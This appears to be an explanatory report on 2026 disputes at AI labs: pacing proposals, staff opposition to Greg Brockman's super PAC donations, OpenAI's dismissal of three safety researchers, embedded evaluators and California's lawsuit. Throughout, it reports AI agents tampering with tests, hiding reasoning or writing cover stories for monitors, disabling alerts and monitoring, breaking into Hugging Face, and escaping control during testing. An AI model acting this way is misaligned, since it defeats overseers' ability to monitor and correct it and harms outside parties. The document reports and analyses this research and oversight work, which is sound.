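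Federal officials had begun holding back models before the letter appeared, and the Democrats' large gains in the November midterm elections made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. On 29 September the large labs signed a voluntary White House accord under which they would police themselves. The government had not made pacing mandatory, and the petitioners had gained no power to enforce it.

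### The dispute over unreleased models

By November some employees wanted more than preparations for a future slowdown. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some employees thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

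The sources described two technical problems. The first comes from reinforcement learning. A model rewarded whenever its program passes a test may learn to tamper with the test instead of writing a better program. More capable models are better at finding such tricks, and they may also learn to bypass safety restrictions if this raises their score.

The second concerns supervision. Researchers have relied on models writing out their reasoning before acting, so that a monitor can catch dangerous plans. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the monitor. If that is right, a model could pass a safety test by behaving well or by concealing its behaviour, and its written reasoning would not show which.

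Staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. A lab could then offer outsiders some of the benefits through, for example, science or mathematics products, without giving them the whole model. Multiple employees said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some sources feared that they would put profits first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson disputed that withholding a model solves the problem, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it, and that it had delayed training a recent model for security reasons.

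Anthropic's objection is sound, and the breach at Hugging Face supports it. The more capable of the two OpenAI models involved was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Keeping such models inside a lab prevents criminals from using them, but the lab may still lose control of them, especially if it uses them on its own software and research. The employees who wanted to stop training had a more consistent answer to this danger than those who wanted only to stop releases.

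The report is hard to evaluate because it relies on anonymous sources. Lab employees may lose their jobs for talking to a reporter, so anonymity is understandable, but readers can't tell how many of the sources worked at each company, how many had seen the tests, or how many employees the report means by "many". Some of the people who described the debates to Mills worked outside the two companies. Worried people are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist about safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the report contains no response from executives to the specific charge about profits.

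Some named people had said similar things. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Two days before the report appeared, Pachocki called for industry-wide limits and said progress beyond them should depend on how well labs understood their models' behaviour. These statements make the general alarm credible, but they don't confirm that particular unreleased models deceived their monitors or that most staff oppose releasing them.

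### The proposals of 30 November

Democrats reacted quickly to the report. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year to act.

Six days after the report, Amodei confirmed part of it in a second essay on pacing. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, recounts that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule for frontier models and delayed pretraining its next one. The delay would last at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" when American labs were rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had previously been unwilling to slow down alone, so this was a real but limited change. Amodei did not attribute the change to staff pressure.

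The delay did not obviously frighten investors. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price before the market opened on the day of Mills' report, but rose more than 10 per cent in trading on the day of Amodei's essay. Other news also affected the price, and one day's trading is weak evidence of how shareholders would react to a six-month pause.

Amodei asked Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and to let the government block dangerous training or releases. He also proposed that a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The wait would address the petitioners' main worry more directly than the labs' other proposals, because it would limit how quickly one generation of AI could build another.

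Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay hours later, arguing for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They wrote that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people could not understand it. Hassabis, by then Google DeepMind's chair, endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

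David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", in which established companies obtain rules that hurt their smaller competitors. He argued that big labs could absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but businesses building many small custom models could not. This is a fair objection to rules that cover every model, but a much weaker one to rules that apply only at the frontier. The proposed waiting period would burden the leading labs most, since they rely most on their newest models to build the next ones.

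By 2 December Congress had passed none of these proposals, and the delays at both companies remained voluntary.

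## OpenAI staff and the president's political donations, 2026

Some OpenAI employees wanted governments to regulate AI and were in a dispute over it with the company's president, Greg Brockman. In 2025 Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, and the group expected another $25 million from them in 2026. In June 2026, after weeks of complaints from staff, Brockman told them he had no plans to give more.

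### What Leading the Future does

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. It started in August 2025 under the strategists Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt. Vlasto had worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and Moffatt for the Republican Mitt Romney's presidential campaign, according to Fortune (2025).

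Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that the group opposes regulations that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, has run ads for a single national standard to replace separate state laws. Companies would have one set of rules to follow instead of as many as fifty, but a weak national standard would also override stronger state protections.

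Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on safety and reporting at the largest AI developers. When Bores ran for Congress, the group spent $8 million against him. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and its two founders gave the group $50 million, twice as much as the Brockmans gave. Gold reports in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs* (2026) that the Brockmans separately gave $25 million to a super PAC that supports President Trump. Brockman had written in 2025 that being in favour of AI did not mean being against regulation.

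### From the staff meeting to Brockman's message

OpenAI maintained that the donation was not a company matter. In February 2026 Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told staff in a memo that the company would not give to super PACs, because it wanted to keep control of its political spending, but that employees could support whomever they liked. The same week, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for more AI regulation.

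Many staff did not accept that the president's politics were separate from the company's. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Lehane to explain OpenAI's relationship with Leading the Future, according to one employee's account in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed a blog post on the subject for employees, according to Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (2026), a report for Semafor based on internal Slack messages. In the post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI wrote that no outside political group spoke for it and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. It also criticised astroturfing, or passing off a paid campaign as a spontaneous public movement.

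The alignment researcher Jason Wolfe welcomed the post and said he disliked much of what he had heard about the group. Another researcher, Shantanu Jain, was glad to have something to show congressional staff.

Transformer found that the separation was less complete than OpenAI suggested. Lehane had advised on setting up the group. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had written in a text message in May that four entities funded his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". Leading the Future and OpenAI both denied that the company had ever funded any of the project. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, but that would mean even someone inside the operation treated the president's money as the company's, which was what the staff had complained about.

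About ten days after the blog post, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the group kept reflecting on the company and had become such a distraction for people there. He said he had been thinking about how to "turn the ship", and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". He did not announce the decision publicly, and The New York Times revealed it on 30 September, more than three months later.

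### How far the staff changed his mind

Brockman's message is the best evidence that staff pressure mattered, because he cited the distraction to staff as a reason for his regret. Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك*, an Arabic summary of Semafor's report, adds that employees had warned managers that the donation was damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic.

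However, the payment was already late by the May meeting. Leading the Future had said in February that the second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter, as Stan notes in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026), but it had not come by the end of March. Staff may have complained earlier in private, or Brockman may have had doubts himself. In a May interview, he said he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions.

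Public anger is another possible cause. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, describes a group so unpopular that association with it had become almost toxic. But some of her examples came too late to explain a decision made in June, such as the open letter against the group that more than 100 Democratic campaign workers wrote in about September. Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. It is probably right, though it had an interest in claiming a victory. Pressure from staff seems to have led an already hesitant donor to refuse.

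### What the donation records show

Some employees also gave money to the other side.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Leading the Future | $50 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | At least $40 million |
| Daniel Ziegler, Anthropic researcher | Dream NYC, which backed Bores | $500,000 |
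| Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, OpenAI research engineer | Dream NYC | $200,000 |
| The same engineer | Guardrails Alliance | $200,000 |

Cerón Uribe had spent four years at OpenAI researching ways to limit AI's harms to society. He told WIRED he feared that this research would "have gone to waste" unless it led to rules that held companies accountable. The Center for Political Accountability (2026) puts his political giving at at least $428,000. The Brockmans' gift to Leading the Future was about 58 times that amount.

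The donation records confirm that a few well-paid OpenAI employees felt strongly enough to oppose Brockman, the company's president, under their own names, but they reveal little about the staff as a whole. *Anställda på Open AI gav pengar till motståndsgrupp*, Omni's Swedish summary of WIRED's story, reports that seven current employees and one former employee gave to Guardrails Alliance. *OpenAI Employees Dropped More Than $296K on Democrats While Republicans Got Nothing*, from the Western Journal, a conservative outlet, counts about $296,000 in political donations by OpenAI employees between April and June, two-thirds of it from a single gift to Dream NYC. In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, Pho and Waldron (2026) describe a split between Brockman and his "top-donating employees", which is more accurate than their headline.

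### Why managers listen to researchers

Although staff could not outspend Brockman, they could leave OpenAI. Belfield argued in 2020 that AI workers had bargaining power because they were scarce, and researchers' pay has risen sharply since then. Packages for the most sought-after researchers reached hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, according to Curi.

Rivals also make it easy for researchers to move. Fortune (2026) reports that Google and Meta have offered researchers large stock packages they can cash out quickly, sometimes within months. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Researchers who leave take knowledge of unfinished projects with them and may use it at a competitor.

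A manager at OpenAI therefore has to weigh the value of a disputed decision against the chance that it drives people away. If the company had to pay $100 million to keep or replace one leading researcher, it would spend four times the donation Brockman dropped. The donation was his own money, so dropping it saved him $25 million and cost OpenAI nothing. That was a much easier concession than giving the Superalignment team computing power or, at Google, giving up a Pentagon contract, so the outcome is weak evidence of what researchers could win if they asked for something expensive.

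An anonymous OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep top research talent. An investor with this view wants managers to listen to dissenters, because the value of the investment depends on them. Meanwhile, Andreessen Horowitz, which also has a stake in OpenAI, was funding the campaign that the dissenters opposed. OpenAI's investors therefore do not all want the same thing, although the anonymous investor was describing how to keep staff, which is a narrower aim than making AI safe.

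Threatening to leave also gives staff only limited leverage. Researchers want equity in OpenAI or Anthropic before the companies list their shares, according to Axios, which gives OpenAI's staff a reason to stay until it lists. They also care about access to computing power, which few employers can match. Brockman's position did not suffer, and by August he was getting more involved at every level of the company as other executives left, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

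### The Illinois and California bills

Researchers and other employees told Curi they had also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers, citing a recent transparency bill in Illinois and a recent independent auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had a lot of internal debate, but that "what we're seeing in our own technology" ultimately drove its positions.

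In Illinois, OpenAI first supported a bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Employees objected, and within weeks the company dropped that bill and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger one, according to Transformer. The company's explanation is hard to apply here because the switch came before the breach at Hugging Face and the release of GPT-6 Astra, which made the risks of its technology so visible. The staff's explanation fits the order of events better. But the liability shield was also controversial outside OpenAI, and nobody has published the discussion in which managers changed their minds.

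On 9 September, Lehane announced in *The AI policy window is open* (2026) that OpenAI supported four California bills. They included SB 813, which would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405, which would set standards for AI auditors. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the four before and had reconsidered after the recent jump in capabilities. This explanation is believable, since the breach had happened by then and OpenAI had just begun to release Astra. OpenAI also risked little by endorsing the bills, because all four had already passed the legislature and needed only the governor's signature.

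The two explanations, staff influence and changes in the technology, overlap because researchers are the first to see what a new model can do. Lehane cited a warning by Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, that the rise of machine intelligence called for "extreme caution". When a researcher like Pachocki persuades the policy team, both staff and technology have changed the company's position. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives were also adapting to a political backlash and wanted to shape regulation because some looked inevitable. Staff influence is therefore a more convincing explanation in Illinois than in California, but it is unproven in both.

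One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner.

### What the staff did not change

Leading the Future kept the first $25 million and went on spending. It had spent $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October and reported $34 million in cash across its network, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing an analysis by The Intercept. That cash was more than the Brockmans had withheld, so the withheld donation probably did little to limit the group's campaign.

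The group spent at least $54 million on the midterms, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won seats in Congress. Two races were still undecided when NDTV Profit published *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The success rate overstates the group's influence, because many of these candidates were in safe seats and had little record on AI. The group intends to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

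The group's public positions softened for a time. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after OpenAI did, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act despite having spent millions against Bores. But the group continued to fund candidates such as Andy Barr of Kentucky, who wants federal law to block state AI rules. OpenAI was also among the backers of a new organisation that would try to prevent bans on data centre construction, Yildirim reports. On 1 October, the day after Brockman's retreat became public, the company dismissed three safety researchers.

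### How long the leverage could last

Researchers can threaten to leave because labs cannot build better models without them, and the labs are trying to change that. Lehane wrote in September that AI agents could do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days, but that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening. His claim about agents and Anthropic's claim that Claude writes most of the company's code are both self-reported, and neither measures how easily a lab could replace its researchers. Writing code is only part of research, and someone still has to choose the experiments and judge the results.

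Some researchers already expect their bargaining power to shrink as AI takes over more of their work, according to Axios. The loss might not be equal. In a hypothetical lab, 100 researchers each contribute 1 per cent of the research until agents take over 80 per cent of it. Five senior researchers then do 10 per cent, because they set the direction and decide which results to trust, and the other 95 share the remaining 10 per cent.

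| | Each person's share before | Each person's share after |
|---|---|---|
| Five senior researchers | 1% | 2% |
| The other 95 | 1% | About 0.1% |

The resignation of one senior researcher could now hurt the lab more than the resignations of many others combined. Labs still compete for people who can automate research. OpenAI reportedly rehired Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the rival lab Thinking Machines, to work on AI that helps improve later AI.

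If power concentrates in this way, a mass threat to quit like the one in 2023 would frighten managers less, because AI agents could keep much of the research going. Dissent would depend on a few people whom the company can court individually with money, titles and computing power. Alex Turner saw the same danger at Google when he considered relying on a handful of stars. The few people whose dissent mattered might also be executives, with less reason to oppose the company's plans.

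Safety researchers could be an exception. If the most capable models hide their reasoning, as employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly feared in November, a lab that delegates its research to agents will need more people who can check whether the agents' work is honest. These specialists would gain leverage only if managers were unwilling to proceed without those checks.

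## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, October 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on the safety of its most advanced models. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, while the three said the company had punished them for their safety work. They had pressed OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable and to let outsiders examine its safety work, and OpenAI said it agreed with both aims.

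### The three researchers

Korbak, 32, wrote his doctorate on training language models to do what people intend, then worked at Anthropic. At OpenAI he helped write the company's safety strategy and investigated why its newest models' reasoning had become harder to follow. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, he became the main technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that examined the incident.

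Balesni, 27, was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. At OpenAI he tested models for such behaviour and worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang, 28, was an intern at OpenAI in 2019 and later led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute. She returned to OpenAI in 2025 and helped run its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The three credit her with coining "pacing" in the sense that the July petition made popular. By their count, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition.

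Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led the 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose subject later took up much of their time at the company. Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

### Why they wanted readable reasoning

Monitorability is how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. For example, a monitor that reads this text can stop an agent that plans to tamper with a test. OpenAI's researchers also used their agents' written reasoning to work out what had happened at Hugging Face.

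Developers adopted written reasoning because it made models better at mathematics and coding, so its benefit for safety was partly luck. They could lose that benefit by adopting a design that performs better but writes less. Most current models have to turn each step into words and read the words back. A different design could pass more information between steps as numbers inside the model, allowing it to reason for longer while leaving less for a monitor to read. Researchers call this hidden reasoning "neuralese".

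AI company staff began discussing such designs in summer 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he said he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

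The proposal needed support from several companies, so Balesni had to talk to people outside OpenAI about a subject close to its most valuable secrets.

### The argument over outside access

Korbak ran into a similar problem during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI had agreed to let METR investigate the incident, but Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. Korbak said he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. The inquiry went ahead in a limited form, and METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help.

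Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers had six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a person's. Their report still revealed how many agents had taken part in the attack, which shows that even limited access can be useful.

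On 12 September, Altman promised to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators and said they would have "employee-like access". Less than three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed the man who had been METR's main technical contact.

### The leak inquiry

On 1 September, The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he also worried that labs might race to build models nobody could monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI was looking for the source of the leak.

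Security investigators called in several employees, including Korbak, Wang and Balesni, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. A week later, managers summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. A guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out.

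The table compares the two accounts, based on the Journal's reporting, OpenAI's statements and the letter that the three published on 8 October.

| Point | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Leak inquiry | It found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information | They did not leak to The Information, do not know who did, and thought the article harmed their own work |
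| Phones and disappearing messages | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the sole reason | Disappearing messages are basic security practice; managers cited them as a reason for dismissing Korbak and Balesni |
| Contact with Greenblatt | By Balesni's account, investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker | Korbak dealt with him during METR's inquiry; Balesni had permission to speak to him and removed company secrets from the proposal first |
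| An executive's email | The company had no problem with Wang's access itself | Wang had asked OpenAI to remove the access nearly a year earlier; she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes |
| Written explanation | The company generally keeps individual employment matters private | They received none |

Greenblatt denies that he passed confidential information to The Information. The three reasonably argue that they had no motive to leak it either, because the article made it harder to negotiate limits with other companies. That argument does not settle whether they told Greenblatt more than OpenAI allowed. The disappearing messages may have contained evidence that could have cleared the three or confirmed the company's suspicion.

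Each researcher reported hearing a different reason. Korbak wrote that he heard only that his dismissal was about how he had communicated with METR, with no details, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said a manager told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he called the dismissals "pretextual". Wang said she heard that she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing the executive's email.

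### What OpenAI said, and what remains unknown

In its first statement, on 1 October, OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broke the trust its work depended on. On 7 October, a research executive told staff in a memo that the company did not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*.

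OpenAI's research leaders gave the fullest reply on 9 October, the day after the three published their letter. In the statement, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full, they described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" but did not say what the breach was. They also wrote that they had championed the three researchers' voices and would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

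If OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes, then either managers did not believe Wang's account that she opened the email by accident, or they had another reason for dismissing her. The researchers mentioned rumours of allegations about a shared board-level memo, but said nobody at OpenAI had raised those allegations with them. It is not known whether the memo is part of the unspecified breach.

At least three explanations fit the known facts. The researchers may have broken an important rule, OpenAI may have used a minor breach as a pretext, or managers may have punished a real breach that they would have overlooked in less outspoken employees. Deciding between these would require the investigation's findings, the policies in force in August, and details of how the company had treated other staff who did the same things, none of which OpenAI's statements include.

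OpenAI has some legitimate reasons for saying little, including its former employees' privacy and the risk of a lawsuit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that it may also have learned from the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who said OpenAI told him exactly which shared document he was fired for. That explanation made the company look worse. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had dismissed Pavel Izmailov in the same inquiry. The earlier cases justify some suspicion but don't prove that OpenAI acted improperly this time.

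### The letter of 8 October

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, made three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside evaluators and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or restrict evaluators' access.
2. It should preserve the monitorability of its frontier models. As long as labs rely on monitorability for safety, they should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further.
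3. It should support open discussion between its safety researchers and outside experts, and set out clearly how employees may work with them.

The researchers did not ask for their jobs back. They addressed the letter to three bodies that, in their words, "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI": the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

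Much less is known about the Mission Advisory Council than about the other two. The letter implies that it has some responsibility for safety but does not describe its members or powers. Its name suggests that it can advise on the company's mission but not overrule management, though this is a guess. It is separate from Mission Alignment, the team that OpenAI closed in February 2026.

A month earlier, on 9 September, the committee had gained a sympathetic member in Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and former Anthropic trustee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry in general was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also wrote that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they could verify.

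Research leaders and spokespeople gave OpenAI's public replies, and none of them spoke for the committee, the group or the council. The committee may have taken up the letter privately. Its published powers do not cover dismissals, but they do cover models, safeguards and the company's safety processes. If fear stops employees from reporting problems, the committee has good reason to investigate, because it depends on information from inside the company.

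### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI had tested embedding outside researchers before Altman made his promise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but the company had someone accompany them and did not let its devices leave the building.

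External evaluators found a flaw that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions from OpenAI's monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to get around security restrictions. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

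OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October. The agreement allowed OpenAI to remove sensitive information from the summary. METR said OpenAI had removed some findings, which the evaluators could not independently disclose. Readers learned that the monitoring system had been weak but could not judge how much the summary omitted.

On 16 November OpenAI announced a larger programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations.

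| Organisation | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment would test its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
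| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site; access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

The agreement with METR suggests that OpenAI did not use the dismissals to cut METR off, although the three had feared it would. OpenAI reached the agreement even though METR had by then hired Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators had reportedly suspected. The fear of narrower access was better founded, because OpenAI acknowledged that METR's alignment assessment would cover less than METR had proposed in October.

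In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the programme did not fulfil Altman's promise. He pointed out that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge of 12 September. He also thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work for OpenAI.

Apollo's agreement limits what it can publish. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that someone had switched off a monitor during an important test, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, such as from computer logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

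These terms give OpenAI considerable control, but they are better for readers than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions, which makes it harder for OpenAI to remove something important unnoticed.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the evaluators could not read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for this kind of work and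 that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

### Anthropic's agreement and the protection of designs

Anthropic announced a more generous agreement with METR in October. METR's staff would get "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal tools, and Anthropic told its employees to share information with them. The main reported exception was information such as model architectures, which Anthropic considered especially likely to leak.

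This exception supports OpenAI's claim that it had valuable information to protect. A model's architecture may be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and someone who understands an important idea can pass it on in a short conversation. Evaluators also see the work of several rival labs, and researchers change employers often. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that ignores unapproved conversations about its designs risks losing that protection.

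Outsiders can check much of what matters about monitorability without knowing how a model is built. They could give it tasks that encourage cheating, then measure how often a monitor catches the cheating by reading the model's reasoning. If the monitor caught 90 per cent of cases in one model and 60 per cent in the next, they would know something had gone wrong, even if they could not explain why.

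This kind of test works only once a model exists. Korbak and Balesni wanted companies to agree in advance not to build certain designs, but an outsider who cannot see a design may be unable to check whether a company is keeping the agreement. A lab could reduce the risk of leaks by letting a few evaluators inspect designs under strict conditions and barring them from joining a competitor for some time afterwards. OpenAI's programme has a protocol on conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", so the company has at least considered this risk.

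### Monitorability after the letter

OpenAI's research leaders accepted the second recommendation, but in weaker terms. The letter had said that OpenAI and other labs should not proceed with developments that made monitoring worse. The leaders agreed that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", but they did not promise in their statement that OpenAI would hold back on its own. OpenAI could support a future agreement among all the labs and still adopt a less readable design in the meantime.

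OpenAI has published evidence that the problem is serious. In early October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research that found models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports both findings, citing a lawsuit by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

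Later in November OpenAI also released data on its models' perplexity over time, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It can reveal when a model's written reasoning drifts away from ordinary language, although normal-looking reasoning can still hide what the model is doing. Publishing the data helps outsiders follow the trend but doesn't oblige OpenAI to stop if the trend gets worse.

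### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI and its nonprofit on 16 November, the day the company announced its four evaluators. Transluce had published its agreement three days earlier, so the lawsuit did not prompt the programme. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about them. Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices.

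According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and heavily limited records. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem every major lab had identified, and said it would continue to cooperate with his office.

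The complaint's introduction covers OpenAI's safety culture and the attack on Hugging Face, but does not mention the three dismissals. Its warning about a possible loss of control "in the very near term", which it attributes to "current and former employees", comes from Christiano's statement on joining OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

In 2025 Bonta secured regular access to OpenAI's senior managers as a condition of not opposing its restructuring. His complaint suggests this access did not give him the information he wanted. A court can order OpenAI to hand over documents that Apollo or METR could publish only with OpenAI's permission, so the lawsuit may eventually reveal more about the company's safety culture than the embedded evaluators can.

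### Whether staff are now afraid

The three warned that their dismissals would frighten their former colleagues. Korbak later told the Journal that people at OpenAI had said they were afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone in a dispute with the company, but current employees who are afraid would be unlikely to say so under their own names.

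OpenAI had tolerated blunt public criticism from the researchers it later dismissed. Balesni had written that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10 per cent. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that the company allowed him to say so. Their posts support OpenAI's claim that it accepts dissent. They also explain why the dismissals could be so alarming to colleagues, who had seen Korbak praise that freedom and then lose his job without a clear public reason.

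Mowshowitz observed in October that people still at OpenAI had not commented on the case. Only weeks earlier, several of Jacob Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic had publicly supported him. The difference is suggestive, but the cases are not equivalent, because Coxon resigned and Anthropic did not accuse him of misconduct. An OpenAI employee who defended the three researchers would have been contradicting an investigation whose findings they may not have seen.

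Some employees still talked to outsiders. In November, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at OpenAI and Anthropic spoke anonymously to Axios about unreleased models. If OpenAI's staff now prefer talking anonymously to a reporter over talking openly to a safety organisation, the dismissals may have made leaks more likely.

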